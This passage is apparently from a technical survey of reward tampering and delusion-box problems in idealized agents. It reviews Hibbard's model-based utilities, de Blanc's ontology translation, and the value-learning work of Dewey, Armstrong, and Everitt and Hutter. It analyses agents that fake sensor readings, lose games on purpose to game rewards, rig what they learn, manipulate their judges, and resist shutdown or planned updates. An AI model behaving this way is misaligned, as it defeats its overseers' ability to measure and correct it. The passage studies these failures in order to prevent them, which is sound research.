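The derivation has other problems. True empowerment is a maximum over every way the agent could choose its actions, but Hayashi and Takahashi substitute the optimal policy. In a deterministic world, an agent with a deterministic policy takes only one sequence of actions, so the mutual information is zero no matter how many options it had. The divergence is also absent from AIXI and the original Self-AIXI. Hayashi and Takahashi add it with a coefficient $\lambda$, and if $\lambda$ is positive, their rule for choosing actions favours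 those to which $\zeta$ gives more probability than $\pi^*$ does. This pushes the agent away from the optimal policy, contrary to the stated purpose.

They also treat curiosity and empowerment as nearly the same drive, but a situation can satisfy one without the other. An astronomer can learn a great deal from a distant star without being able to affect it, while the operator of a familiar control panel has plenty of control and nothing to learn. KL-KSA would choose to observe the star, and an agent that maximized empowerment would choose to operate the panel.

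A simpler reason to expect a knowledge-seeker to want some power is that power helps it learn. In the lever example, KL-KSA protected its sensors because it needed them to learn. For the same reason, an agent with a long horizon would resist being switched off in the middle of an investigation, and it might want materials and energy for its experiments. The usual arguments about reward agents already cover this kind of instrumental power-seeking. One difference is that the supply of information is limited, so a knowledge-seeker's interest in staying in control fades as it runs out of things to learn, though that could take a very long time in a world as complicated as ours. A reward agent can always make its future reward slightly safer.

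## Utility computed from a learned model of the environment

A knowledge-seeking agent has little reason to fabricate its observations, but it values only information, so nobody can direct it to build a wall or look after a patient. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) looked for a utility function that designers could define in terms of things in the world and that would still give the agent no reason to use a delusion box.

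Hibbard's proposal began with introspection. He writes that his dogs are out of sight, but he is confident that they are in the kitchen and, because he can't hear them, that they are resting. He therefore judges that they are reasonably happy, which matters to him. He bases this judgement on a mental model built from earlier observations. If he watches a film that evening, it will change his model of a make-believe world but not his model of the real one. Hibbard wanted artificial agents to evaluate their situation in the same way.

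### Two steps from history to utility

In the first step, the agent picks the single most probable model of its environment:

$$\lambda(h) = \arg\max_{q}\, P(h \mid q)\, \rho(q).$$

Here $q$ ranges over programs that have finite memory and can make random choices, and $P(h \mid q)$ is the probability that $q$ prints the observations in $h$ when it reads the actions in $h$. For example, a program that prints 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise gives the observations 1, 0, 1 a probability of $0.8 \cdot 0.2 \cdot 0.8 = 0.128$. The prior $\rho(q) = 2^{-|q|}$ again gives shorter programs more weight.

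This agent models the environment with a single program instead of averaging over all programs as AIXI does. Hibbard argues that one stochastic program describes a stochastic environment more simply than a distribution over deterministic programs does. A single model also gives the utility function a definite set of variables to refer to, whereas each program in a mixture would have its own variables.

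Another advantage is that a computer can find $\lambda(h)$, at least in principle. The original paper gave no algorithm for this, but Hibbard later proved in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* that one exists. For any finite history, some program can print it with probability 1 by storing the observations in a table. A longer program has a lower prior and can't make up for it by giving the history a higher probability, because 1 is the maximum. The agent therefore has to check only the finitely many programs no longer than the table program, although the time this takes grows exponentially with the length of the history.

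In the second step, the agent computes utility from the internal states of the chosen model. A random program can reach the same observations through different sequences of states, so the agent averages over the sequences $z$ that fit the history:

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z), \qquad q = \lambda(h).$$

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) gives an example of a program with two internal states, X and Y. For one three-step history, only two sequences of states fit the observations. The program stays in X after the first step in the sequence with probability 0.024, and moves to Y in the sequence with probability 0.2. If the utility function assigns 1 to having been in Y after the first step and 0 otherwise, the history has utility $0.2/0.224 \approx 0.89$, even though the agent never observes the state directly.

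Utility computed from a learned model is still a function of the history, so it fits Ring and Orseau's template. It depends on the agent's actions as well as its observations, unlike the utility functions of their reward-seeking and goal-seeking agents. While learning the model, the agent is supposed to find out for itself which actions fabricate observations.

### Describing a variable before it exists

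An agent needs a utility function from its first step, when it has no model yet. Hibbard therefore has the agent use a training utility function that rewards learning until some step $M$, then switch to the model-based one. Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking utility, $-\rho(h)$, could serve as the training function. The agent might choose $M$ itself by checking how well its model predicts. In most real settings it should keep learning after step $M$, so Hibbard suggests mixing the two functions or alternating between them.

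The designer also can't name a variable in a model that the agent hasn't learned yet. Instead, the designer writes a specification, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", and software searches the learned model for a matching structure. A specification of a person could include a name and address, a physical description, photographs and recordings. If nothing in the model matches, the agent fails or keeps learning, since a later model may contain a match.

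Computing utility from a learned model requires the designer to know something about the environment. In chess the designer knows everything and can write the model by hand. In the physical world the designer knows enough to describe people and objects. A designer who knows nothing about the environment cannot define a model-based utility function. Hibbard doubts that reward does better, because knowing that a signal accurately indicates what the agent should do is already significant knowledge about the environment. He assumes that suitable matching algorithms exist and does not explain how they work.

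### Guessing a hidden variable

Hibbard's first example has an environment with three binary variables, $s$, $r$ and $v$, which change at each step as follows:

$$s_t = \begin{cases} r_{t-1} \oplus v_{t-1} & \text{with probability } 0.99 \\ \text{the opposite value} & \text{with probability } 0.01 \end{cases} \qquad r_t = s_{t-1}, \qquad v_t = r_{t-1}.$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means "exclusive or", which is 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they agree. Without disruptions, the variables repeat a cycle of seven steps:

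| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s$ (visible) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $r$ (hidden) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $v$ (visible) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A disruption, which has a 1% chance of occurring, makes the environment jump to a different point in the cycle or, from step 7, to a state where all three variables are 0. The environment stays in that all-zero state until the next disruption.

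The agent has two inputs, $o$ and $p$, and controls four binary action variables. The variable $a$ is a guess, and $b$ is a switch that operates a simple delusion box. When $b = 0$, the inputs show the true values of $s$ and $v$. When $b = 1$, they show the agent's other two action variables, $c$ and $d$. The agent's actions have no effect on $s$, $r$ or $v$. The designer specifies a utility of 1 when $a$ matches $r$, the environment variable that neither input shows, and 0 when it doesn't.

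During training, the agent's inputs repeat a seven-step pattern. Two binary variables have only four combinations, too few for a seven-step cycle, so the environment must contain a third variable. If the agent overwrites its inputs for a few steps and then stops, the pattern usually resumes at the point it would have reached anyway, so the position in the cycle must be stored outside the inputs. Hibbard wrote a short program to test 1,458 combinations of simple rules and starting values, and only the rules above reproduced the pattern. Once the agent has learned these rules, it can match the specification to $r$, since $s$ and $v$ are both visible through its inputs.

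The utility of a history is then the probability that the latest guess was right:

$$u(h) = \begin{cases} P(r_t = 1 \mid h, q) & \text{if } a_t = 1 \\ P(r_t = 0 \mid h, q) & \text{if } a_t = 0. \end{cases}$$

Hibbard's Proposition 3 states that this agent will never set $b$ to 1. The value of $r$ stays the same whatever the agent writes into its own inputs, and the agent's model reflects this. Overwriting the inputs only deprives the agent of information it needs for guessing.

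Since $r$ copies the previous value of $s$, an agent that saw $s$ at the last step knows $r$ for certain. (Hibbard's book gives its accuracy as 99%, which slightly understates the value of observing $s$.) If the agent overwrote its inputs at the last step, it has to predict $s$ from earlier values and will be right 99% of the time. A single fabricated observation thus lowers expected utility by 0.01 and brings no benefit. If the agent keeps the switch on, the errors build up. Its next guess is right 96% of the time after seven steps and 72% after 70, and eventually it does no better than chance.

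### Predicting a visible variable

In the second example, the utility function refers to something the agent can see. The agent has one input, which shows a binary variable $s$ unless the agent overwrites it. Two other variables act as a counter, and every fourth step the environment sets $s$ at random. The agent gets utility 1 for correctly guessing the next value of $s$.

An agent that watches $s$ is always right on three of every four steps and right half the time on the fourth, so its average utility is $(1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875$. Hibbard's figure of 0.875 is correct only if the agent sees the current value before guessing the next one. In the framework he defines, actions come before observations, so the agent has to guess two steps ahead and its average utility is 0.75. An agent that always overwrites its input averages 0.5, so permanent tampering is a bad choice in both cases.

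But occasional tampering does not reduce the agent's expected utility in this example. Because $s$ does not change between random draws, the agent needs to look only once every four steps and is indifferent about what its input shows at the other three. Hibbard points out the same limit for deterministic environments, where an agent with an accurate model can predict everything and no longer needs observations. In his book he replies that our universe is fundamentally random. The second example shows that this reply is incomplete, because even a random environment can have periods when observing is useless. An indifferent agent has no reason to deceive itself, but it would switch off its sensors if they used energy that it wanted for something else.

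Hibbard explains both examples by saying that the agent has to "sharpen the probabilities" in its utility calculation, and so must keep observing. But that need depends on the utility function, and both examples reward correct guesses. Suppose instead that the utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 when he is not, and the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that he is healthy. Its expected utility is 0.7. A medical test that settles the question has a 70% chance of leaving the agent with a utility of 1 and a 30% chance of leaving it with 0, so the expected utility of taking the test is also 0.7. The test is useful only if the agent could do something about a bad result.

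Hibbard describes the lack of a general theorem as a limitation of the paper, which uses two examples to show that some agents do not delude themselves. Extending the result to more complicated worlds depends on whether the specification identifies the right variable, which model the agent uses to score the future, and how accurate that model is.

### When the agent's concepts change

The observations in the first example show that the environment has a third variable, but they don't fully determine what it is. Let $x$ be 1 when $r$ and $s$ differ and 0 when they agree. We could rewrite all the rules in terms of $s$, $x$ and $v$, and the new model would predict the same observations. Its one unobserved variable would be $x$, so the specification would match $x$ instead of $r$. An agent that guessed $x$ correctly would be right about $r$ only when $s$ is 0, at three steps out of seven, so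 by the designer's standard it would do worse than by tossing a coin.

Hibbard's agent avoids this error because the rules for $x$ are longer and the prior favours short programs. But several models can make the same predictions, and the agent's goal can depend on which of them is shortest in the chosen programming language. Hibbard proves in his book that, for a broad class of environments, the most probable model comes to behave much like the true one as the history grows. The proof covers only the observations the model predicts, and two models that agree on these can have different internal variables.

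The problem gets worse if the agent replaces its model while pursuing its goal. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent that models the world with classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers have defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms, in which case the agent can no longer evaluate states. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is an agent's account of what exists. AIXI avoids it because its utility depends on percepts, which remain the same when the model changes.

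De Blanc's solution is to translate states of the new model into states of the old one and then apply the old utility function. The translation $\varphi$ assigns each new state a probability distribution over old states, and a second map $\psi$ goes the other way. A good pair of maps lets each model simulate the other. We can translate a new state into the old model, predict there what an action will do, translate the result back, and compare it with the new model's own prediction. If $T^x$ gives a model's transitions under action $x$ and $A$ gives its observations, the maps should minimize

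$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \varphi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \varphi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \varphi T_1^x \psi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \psi),$$

where subscript 0 marks the old model, subscript 1 marks the new one, and $D$ adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergences between matching columns.

He tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four cells, then discovers a fifth. It can tell when it is at either end but can't distinguish the cells in between. A search program mapped each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and mapped the new middle cell to the old second and third cells with probability about one half each. The agent's goal survived, with a utility of 1 for the right end and 0 everywhere else. A goal in the interior would have become less definite. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second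 of four cells, the second of five would have had a utility of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5.

This method would also handle the model with $x$. A map that turns $x$ back into $r$ makes every term in the sum zero, so an agent that had linked its goal to $r$ would keep that goal. Matching the specification again, this time to the new model, would pick out $x$ and change the goal. Translation therefore seems safer, provided that the first match was correct.

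The corridor is an easy case because the agent can see when it has reached its goal. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and impractical for large models, and it assumes that the agent's inputs and actions stay the same. In ten runs, his program found several different solutions, and he reported the best one. The example doesn't show whether a goal like "John Smith is healthy" would carry over to a new understanding of biology as well as "the right end" carried over to a corridor with a fifth cell.

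### Today's model or tomorrow's

When an agent imagines a future in which it has overwritten its inputs, it could score that future with its present model or with the one it would have by then. Hibbard's first paper is ambiguous about this. The formulas define a model for every history, which seems to imply that the agent scores each imagined history with the model defined for that history. But the proof of Proposition 3 scores every future with the model the agent has at the end of its training.

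For a full Bayesian agent, one that keeps every possible environment in its mixture, the choice makes no difference on average. Let $G$ be some fact the agent cares about, for example that a wall is finished, and let $P$ be its probabilities over environments and their states. After history $h$ and action $a$, the credence in $G$ that it expects to have once it sees the next observation is

$$\sum_o P(o \mid ha)\, P(G \mid hao) = \sum_o P(G, o \mid ha) = P(G \mid ha).$$

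The right-hand side is the probability the agent now gives to the wall being finished if it takes the action. Laying bricks can raise this probability, but painting a picture of a wall on the camera lens can't, so the agent can't expect the picture to make it more confident.

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 20% chance that the wall is finished, and its camera is right 90% of the time. If it looks without tampering with the camera, it has a 26% chance of seeing a finished wall, which would raise its credence to 69%. Otherwise its credence will fall to 3%. Its expected credence is therefore still 20%. If it makes the camera show a finished wall, it is certain to see one, but its credence will stay at 20% because it knows it produced the picture. An agent that remembered the picture but forgot having made it would end up at 69% every time. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent resembles this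 forgetful agent, because its test for success uses only the observations, not the actions.

The agent can still fool itself by accident. If a button might either finish the wall or only fake the camera image, the agent may press it because the wall might get built. This gamble is reasonable given the agent's beliefs, and if it learned that the button only affects the camera, it would no longer choose to press it.

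Hibbard's agent chooses a single model of its environment and discards the rest. When it computes utility, it averages over the possible states of that model, so it accounts for uncertainty within the model but not for uncertainty about which model is correct. Suppose an automatic bricklayer is working out of sight, and the agent has two models of it. In the first, which has a probability of 0.6, the machine is broken and there is no wall. In the second, which has a probability of 0.4, the machine works and the wall is finished. The agent adopts the first model because it is more probable, and so computes a utility of 0.

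Now the agent checks with a camera that always shows a finished wall correctly but sometimes makes an unfinished one look finished. The agent can also smear the lens, which makes this error more common.

| | Clean lens | Smeared lens |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an unfinished wall looks finished | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Probability of the second model after a finished-looking picture | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| Chance of adopting the second model, as predicted by the first | 0.1 | 0.6 |
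| Credence in the wall that a full Bayesian expects to have | 0.4 | 0.4 |

With either lens, a finished-looking picture makes the second model more probable than the first, and the second model gives a utility of 1. If the agent uses its future models to score future histories, it expects a utility of 0.6 from smearing the lens and 0.1 from leaving it clean. It therefore prefers to smear the lens, even though it will remember doing so and allow for it. The smear has to be moderate, because if unfinished walls looked finished 70% of the time, a finished-looking picture would be too weak as evidence to change the agent's model. A full Bayesian gains nothing from either lens, because its credence moves in proportion to the evidence and doesn't jump between 0 and 1.

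Hibbard's later work removes this incentive by using one fixed model, learned from the history up to the present, both to predict and to score every imagined future. The Bayesian argument then applies within that model. In the example, every picture scores 0 under the first model because it contains no wall to photograph. But the agent now also has no reason to find out whether the second model is true, even though there is a 40% chance that it is. Its training utility function has to supply that reason.

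Fixing the model for one decision doesn't settle what happens when the agent updates it before the next. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) examines Hibbard's proposal as "belief-based rewards", in which the reward function takes the agent's beliefs as input instead of its observations. One model might represent 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), while another might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first model would then encourage the opposite behaviour under the second.

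An agent that foresees this may try to preserve its present model, or to make sure any update comes with a matching change to the reward function. The paper shows that an agent lacks this incentive if it plans as though its present model would choose all its later actions, as long as the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. Such an agent lets its model change because it ignores the consequences of the change, so it may later undo its own earlier work.

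### When the model is wrong

A model-based utility function is reliable only if the model is accurate. Hibbard replied to this worry in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* with the example of a pistol lying on a table. If he mistook it for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself in the head while trying to dry his hair. He argues that an agent with an inaccurate model will have serious failures that are much simpler than wireheading.

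This is true, but it assumes that the agent encounters errors in its model only by chance. An agent that searches through many plans will tend to choose those that its model overrates, so even a rare error that makes a useless action look valuable may greatly affect its behaviour. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* describes a related danger. If the reward function gives the wrong reward for certain beliefs, the agent may be able to "game" it by causing itself to hold those beliefs. The paper concludes that Hibbard's approach prevents tampering with inputs only if the reward function correctly determines from the agent's beliefs whether the task is done.

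The model must also represent whatever the utility function depends on. If a program has learned only to predict observations, representing something that no observation could ever reveal doesn't improve its predictions, and a preference for short programs will remove it. This is not a problem in Hibbard's first example, because the hidden $r$ becomes the visible $v$ one step later. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar case in which an agent collects diamonds and can corrupt its view of them. Since the agent could later restore its view, keeping track of where the diamonds really are will improve its predictions.

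Even with good evidence, the most probable model may be false. In the first example, the 1% disruptions might happen to coincide with the steps at which the agent guessed 1, and the agent would then conclude that its guesses affect $s$. Hibbard's book bounds the risk of such errors. At any given time, a false model that is $k$ bits longer than the true one has at most a $2^{-k}$ chance of being the more probable of the two, or about one in a thousand for ten extra bits. The bound does not limit the risk from shorter false models, and the book notes that an unlucky early history can leave the agent with the wrong model permanently.

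### Hibbard's later designs

Hibbard split learning and acting between two agents because acting on a poor model is risky. In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* and the later book, the first agent builds a model of the world without acting. It learns by observing people interact with many limited assistants, each of which talks to one person. The designers decide how much history and computing power the first agent gets. A second agent then uses the finished model to act.

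The second agent's utility function also uses the model to estimate what people want. The agent has simulated people of the present explore possible futures and rate each one from 0 to 1, then combines their ratings. Both the model and the simulated people date from before the action being evaluated. Hibbard uses present people because an agent that asked people as they would be in each future could raise its score by changing them into people who were easier to please.

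The model and the utility function will both go out of date. The model is an approximation that should improve with experience, and people's values change. Hibbard asks whether we would want our world run according to the prejudices of past centuries. But if the agent chooses actions using its present utility function, the agent may try to prevent the updates its designers have planned. Hibbard calls this an inconsistency between the agent's utility function and its definition.

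Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, tries to resolve the conflict by having the agent learn the value of actions from experience. For each past action, the agent adds up the discounted utility that followed, and it learns a model that predicts this total for possible next actions. Hibbard compares this to predicting a chess program's rating from how many moves ahead it searches. Because the agent also models its own calculations, it can learn that more computing power would bring it more utility.

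To evaluate the past, the agent again has to choose a model and a set of judges. If it uses those from just before each action, it will learn how its utility function changes over time and won't need to resist the updates, but it may also learn that changing people leads to higher ratings. If it uses the same model and judges for all its past actions, it can't learn this, but it will again be in conflict with later updates. Hibbard uses the judges from just before each action and has the agent compare their rating of what followed with the ratings that later people give to the same events. If the later ratings are higher, the agent treats the action as having corrupted the judges and gives it a value of 0.

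He offers three versions of the filter. Say the original judges rate the results of an action at 0.4, and people at the next three steps rate the same results at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4. The differences are −0.1, 0.1 and 0. The strictest version forbids any positive difference, so the action fails. The second requires only that the average not be positive, so the action passes. The third gives more weight to later differences, and the action fails because the weighted sum, $1(-0.1) + 2(0.1) + 3(0) = 0.1$, is positive.

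None of these versions checks why the ratings went up, so people who grow fond of a new park would count as corrupted judges, as would people whose opinions changed for reasons unrelated to the agent. The filter also applies only to past actions, so whether the agent avoids a new way of manipulating people depends on how well its model generalizes from the ways it has already tried. Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that the agent would avoid new ways, and suggests estimating the probability instead.

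## Treating reward as evidence about the true utility

Hibbard's designer has to specify the goal before the agent has learned a model. A reward agent doesn't need this specification, but it will use a delusion box once it is confident enough that one exists. A value-learning agent assumes that some utility function is correct and treats its observations, including any rewards, as evidence about which one.

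### Dewey's value learners

In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) proposed this approach for hypothetical agents far more intelligent than people. He objected that reinforcement learning in the real world can only produce agents whose goal is to maximize expected reward. Because people have other goals, he expected such agents to often work at cross-purposes with us.

A value learner has a pool $\mathcal{U}$ of possible utility functions and a rule $P(u \mid h)$ that gives the probability that $u$ is the correct one after history $h$. It chooses

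$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{h_m} P(h_m \mid ha) \sum_{u \in \mathcal{U}} P(u \mid h_m)\, u(h_m).$$

Here $h_m$ is a complete history up to the agent's last step, $m$, and $P(h_m \mid ha)$ is the probability of that history if the agent takes action $a$ now and chooses well afterwards. The inner sum is the history's average score across all the functions in the pool, weighted by the probability the agent would assign to each function at the end of that history.

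The predictions can come from a universal prior, but the designer has to supply the pool of candidate utility functions and the rule for weighing them against evidence. Dewey therefore claims only that a value learner can learn any utility function if its designers specify what counts as evidence about it.

A LessWrong post, *value learners and wireheading*, points out that the inner sum depends only on the history, so it is itself a utility function:

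$$\bar u(h) = \sum_{u \in \mathcal{U}} P(u \mid h)\, u(h).$$

A value learner therefore fits Ring and Orseau's template, with a horizon function that counts only the last step. If the pool contains a single utility function, the agent has a fixed utility, and if that function is total reward, the agent is a reward agent. Protection from delusion has to come from the rule $P(u \mid h)$, not from uncertainty about utility alone.

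### When an agent avoids the answer

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) shows how the rule can go wrong, using an example from an Eddie Izzard sketch. An agent gives equal probability to a utility function that counts cakes and one that counts deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it may first ask which function is correct. If it doesn't ask, its best option is to cause three deaths, which has an expected utility of $0.5 \cdot 3 = 1.5$.

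Suppose the agent scores the future with its present, evenly split values. If it asks, it will bake a cake half the time and cause three deaths half the time. Asking is therefore worth $0.5 \cdot 0.5 + 0.5 \cdot 1.5 = 1$, so the agent refuses to ask. Dewey's formula avoids this mistake because it scores each history with the probabilities the agent would have by then. Asking is then worth $0.5 \cdot 1 + 0.5 \cdot 3 = 2$, so the agent asks.

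A second problem remains if the agent can already predict that the answer will be "cake", but its rule changes the probabilities only when it hears the answer. Asking is now worth 1 and staying ignorant is still worth 1.5, so the agent causes three deaths. If its options were instead three cakes or one death, it would put some effort into getting the same answer.

A full Bayesian would not behave like this about facts, since it can't expect new evidence to raise or lower its credence on average. Armstrong turns this into a condition for values, called conservation of expected ethics, which requires that no action change the expected probability of any utility function:

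$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(u) \text{ after } a\big] = P(u) \quad \text{for every } u \text{ and } a.$$

The condition still allows learning. An answer can move a probability from 0.5 to 0 or 1, as long as the agent considered both answers equally likely beforehand.

Armstrong found that even this isn't enough when a statement mixes facts and values. Suppose the agent can make either three of the easier option or one of the harder, and will learn whether cake or death is easier before it acts. Cake and death are equally likely to be right, so it expects a utility of 1.5 from making three of the easier one. If a reliable source then says that the harder option is right, the agent will make one of that instead, for a utility of 1. It would therefore rather not hear the statement, even though the statement leaves cake and death equally likely to be right. Armstrong's stronger condition requires the equation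 to hold given any fact, such as "cake is easy". He was unsure how to build an agent that meets this condition, or whether it is too strict to be useful.

### Value reinforcement learning

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) judged earlier value-learning proposals, including Dewey's, to be speculative or vague. They built a concrete version in which the evidence about the true utility is an ordinary reward signal.

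The agent takes one action $a$, which leads to a state $s$. The state has two parts, an inner state $\check s$ (the chessboard and the rest of the world) and a self-delusion function $d_s$ (the condition of the agent's sensors). A principal, such as a chess referee, observes the state and sends out the inner reward $\check r = u^*(s)$, where $u^*$ is the true utility function. The agent never sees $\check r$. It receives

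$$r = d_s(\check r).$$

When the sensors work, $d_s$ is the identity function $d^{\text{id}}$, and the agent receives the reward the referee sent. The constant functions $d^1$ and $d^0$ return 1 and 0 respectively, whatever the referee sent. Everitt and Hutter also consider a function that reverses the sign of the reward.

The agent has two sets of beliefs. $B(s \mid a)$ and $B(r \mid s)$ predict the next state and the reward the agent will observe, as in any reward agent with a model. $C(u)$ is a prior over utility functions, and it implies a probability that state $s$ is really worth $r$:

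$$C(r \mid s) = \sum_{u\,:\,u(s) = r} C(u).$$

If the sensors work, $B$ and $C$ should agree. If the reward sensor is stuck at 1, $B(1 \mid s)$ is close to 1, but $C(1 \mid s)$ is high only if the prior puts most of its weight on utility functions that assign $s$ a value of 1.

The agent learns by treating the observed reward as if it were the inner one. After reward $r$ in state $s$, it discards every utility function that gives $s$ a different value and rescales the weights of the rest to get $C(u \mid s, r)$. The value of an action is the utility it expects by the functions it will then believe in:

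$$V(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a) \sum_r B(r \mid s) \sum_u C(u \mid s, r)\, u(s).$$

### Losing at chess on purpose

Everitt and Hutter's example has two inner states, one neutral and one in which the agent has lost a chess game. The pool contains two utility functions. Both assign 0 to the neutral state, but $u_1$ assigns −1 to the loss and $u_2$ assigns it 1. The true function is $u_1$, and the agent's prior is $C(u_1) = 2/3$ and $C(u_2) = 1/3$. The agent can choose both the inner state and the condition of its sensor.

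| Action | Observed reward | What the agent then believes | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay neutral, honest sensor | 0 | $u_1$ with probability 2/3 | 0 |
| Lose, honest sensor | −1 (probability 2/3) or 1 (probability 1/3) | $u_1$ after −1, $u_2$ after 1 | −1/3 |
| Lose, sensor stuck at 1 | 1 | $u_2$ for certain | 1 |

The agent loses on purpose and makes its sensor report a reward of 1. Only $u_2$, which assigns high utility to losing, is compatible with that reward, so the agent becomes certain that $u_2$ is the true utility function. It has chosen its actions to produce evidence for the function that is easier to satisfy.

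This happens because the functions that survive a reward of $r$ in state $s$ are exactly those with $u(s) = r$. Their average is therefore also $r$, and the value of an action reduces to its expected observed reward. Everitt and Hutter prove that the unconstrained value learner is equivalent to a reward agent. (The proof assumes that at least one function in the pool is compatible with each reward the agent might receive.)

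### The consistency constraint

Their solution uses the disagreement between $B$ and $C$ as a sign of tampering. An action is consistency-preserving if

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s) \quad \text{for every reward } r \text{ and every state } s \text{ with } B(s \mid a) > 0.$$

The constrained agent takes the consistency-preserving action with the highest $V(a)$. In the chess example, losing with the sensor stuck at 1 does not preserve consistency, because $B$ assigns probability 1 to a reward of 1, while $C$ assigns it only 1/3. Both honest actions preserve consistency, and the agent prefers the neutral state, worth 0, to the loss, worth −1/3.

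The theorem states that, for actions that pass, the value simplifies to

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\, C(u)\, u(s).$$

The proof takes one line. For an action that passes, we can replace $B(r \mid s)$ with $C(r \mid s)$, and averaging the updated beliefs over the rewards that $C$ itself predicts gives back the prior:

$$\sum_r C(u \mid s, r)\, B(r \mid s) = \sum_r C(u \mid s, r)\, C(r \mid s) = C(u).$$

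The agent's expected future belief in each utility function therefore equals its present belief, which is Armstrong's first condition. The observed reward no longer appears in the value, so the agent can't gain by changing that reward, but it can still learn from the reward it gets. In Everitt and Hutter's analogy, deciding to look inside a fridge shouldn't change your belief about whether there is milk, but seeing milk should.

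Only the constraint makes this agent choose differently from a plain reward agent. Since $V(a)$ equals expected reward for every action, a plain reward agent under the same constraint would make the same choice. Value learning supplies the second set of beliefs, $C$, which is needed for comparison with $B$.

In a test with 20 states, ten utility functions and rewards from −3 to 3, the reward agent always chose a state in which its sensor reported 3. Under most settings, the constrained agent could take only actions that left its sensor accurate. The agents could go directly to any state and knew what each sensor would do, so the test mainly checks the algebra.

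### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies only if at least one action satisfies the constraint. This is hard for a universal agent to meet, because it assigns some probability to almost anything. If an action has even a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to a state with a broken reward sensor, the constraint forbids it, because $B$ and $C$ disagree in that state. Everitt and Hutter ask whether the constraint could hold on average over states instead, but leave this open.

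The agent might also delude itself without any incentive to. With these weights, neither $d^0$ nor the sign reversal satisfies the constraint in the losing state of the chess example, although Everitt and Hutter write that both do. $C$ assigns zero probability to a reward of 0 there, and the reversal swaps the probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. But if the two functions had equal weight, the reversal would satisfy the constraint, and the agent would become certain of the wrong function. The theorem implies only that the agent has nothing to gain from this. Everitt and Hutter assume that sensors stay accurate unless the agent deliberately tampers with them, and they expect tampering to take some effort.

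Indifference is less reassuring when the agent acts more than once, because the theorem covers only a single action followed by a single reward, where what the agent learns never affects what it does next. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives a chess example with a later step. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent is normally rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent may reverse the reward so that it gets 1 if its opponent wins. White's victory is the goal with probability 1/2 either way, so the reversal leaves the expected goal unchanged. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning. If the agent would win half its games when trying to win and could lose all of them on purpose, the reversal raises its expected reward from 0.5 to 1.

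Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process unriggable if the agent's policy can't change the expected reward function, as in this example. They call it uninfluenceable if the agent is learning a fact about its environment $\mu$ that its actions can't change:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h).$$

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the coin toss shows that an unriggable process can be influenceable. The main illustration is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker, which gives a reward of 10, or a doctor, which gives 1. If the parents are sure to agree, asking either one reveals the same fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the mother is sure to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask. The child will ask the mother even if doing so loses 1 point under both reward functions, because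 $10 - 1 = 9$ is still more than 1.

A trained agent in a small gridworld version also learned to avoid asking. Both parents would have said "doctor", but until the agent asked, its rule kept the two careers equally likely. It went directly to the banker's money for a nominal reward of 4.9 (half of 10, minus a small cost for moving), but earned −0.1 under the reward function it would have learned by asking.

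Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to define the agent's goal by what would have happened without its influence. An agent told to maximize the reward function someone writes in an envelope an hour from now can write that function itself. If its goal is instead to maximize the function the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, writing in the envelope doesn't change the goal. In the gridworld, an agent whose goal was set by the answer it would have got by going straight to the mother collected the doctor's stethoscope for a reward of 0.9.

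### What the designer still has to supply

Value learning with the constraint has an advantage over a fixed utility function because the designer can guide the agent with rewards, without having to list the ways it might tamper with its sensors or identify those ways in its internal model. But the designer still has to choose a set of utility functions and a prior that agrees with the agent's reward predictions whenever the sensors are accurate.

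Everitt and Hutter suggest inferring $C$ from the rewards predicted in a few states where the designer is sure that the sensors are accurate. In the chess example, a trusted prediction that an accurately sensed loss would bring −1 with probability 2/3 gives $C(u_1) = 2/3$. The neutral state would not help determine $C$, because both functions give it 0. In their test, two well-chosen states were enough to recover the weights of all ten functions. They don't know how well this works if no prior over the pool fits exactly, or whether one could make universal priors for $B$ and $C$ agree.

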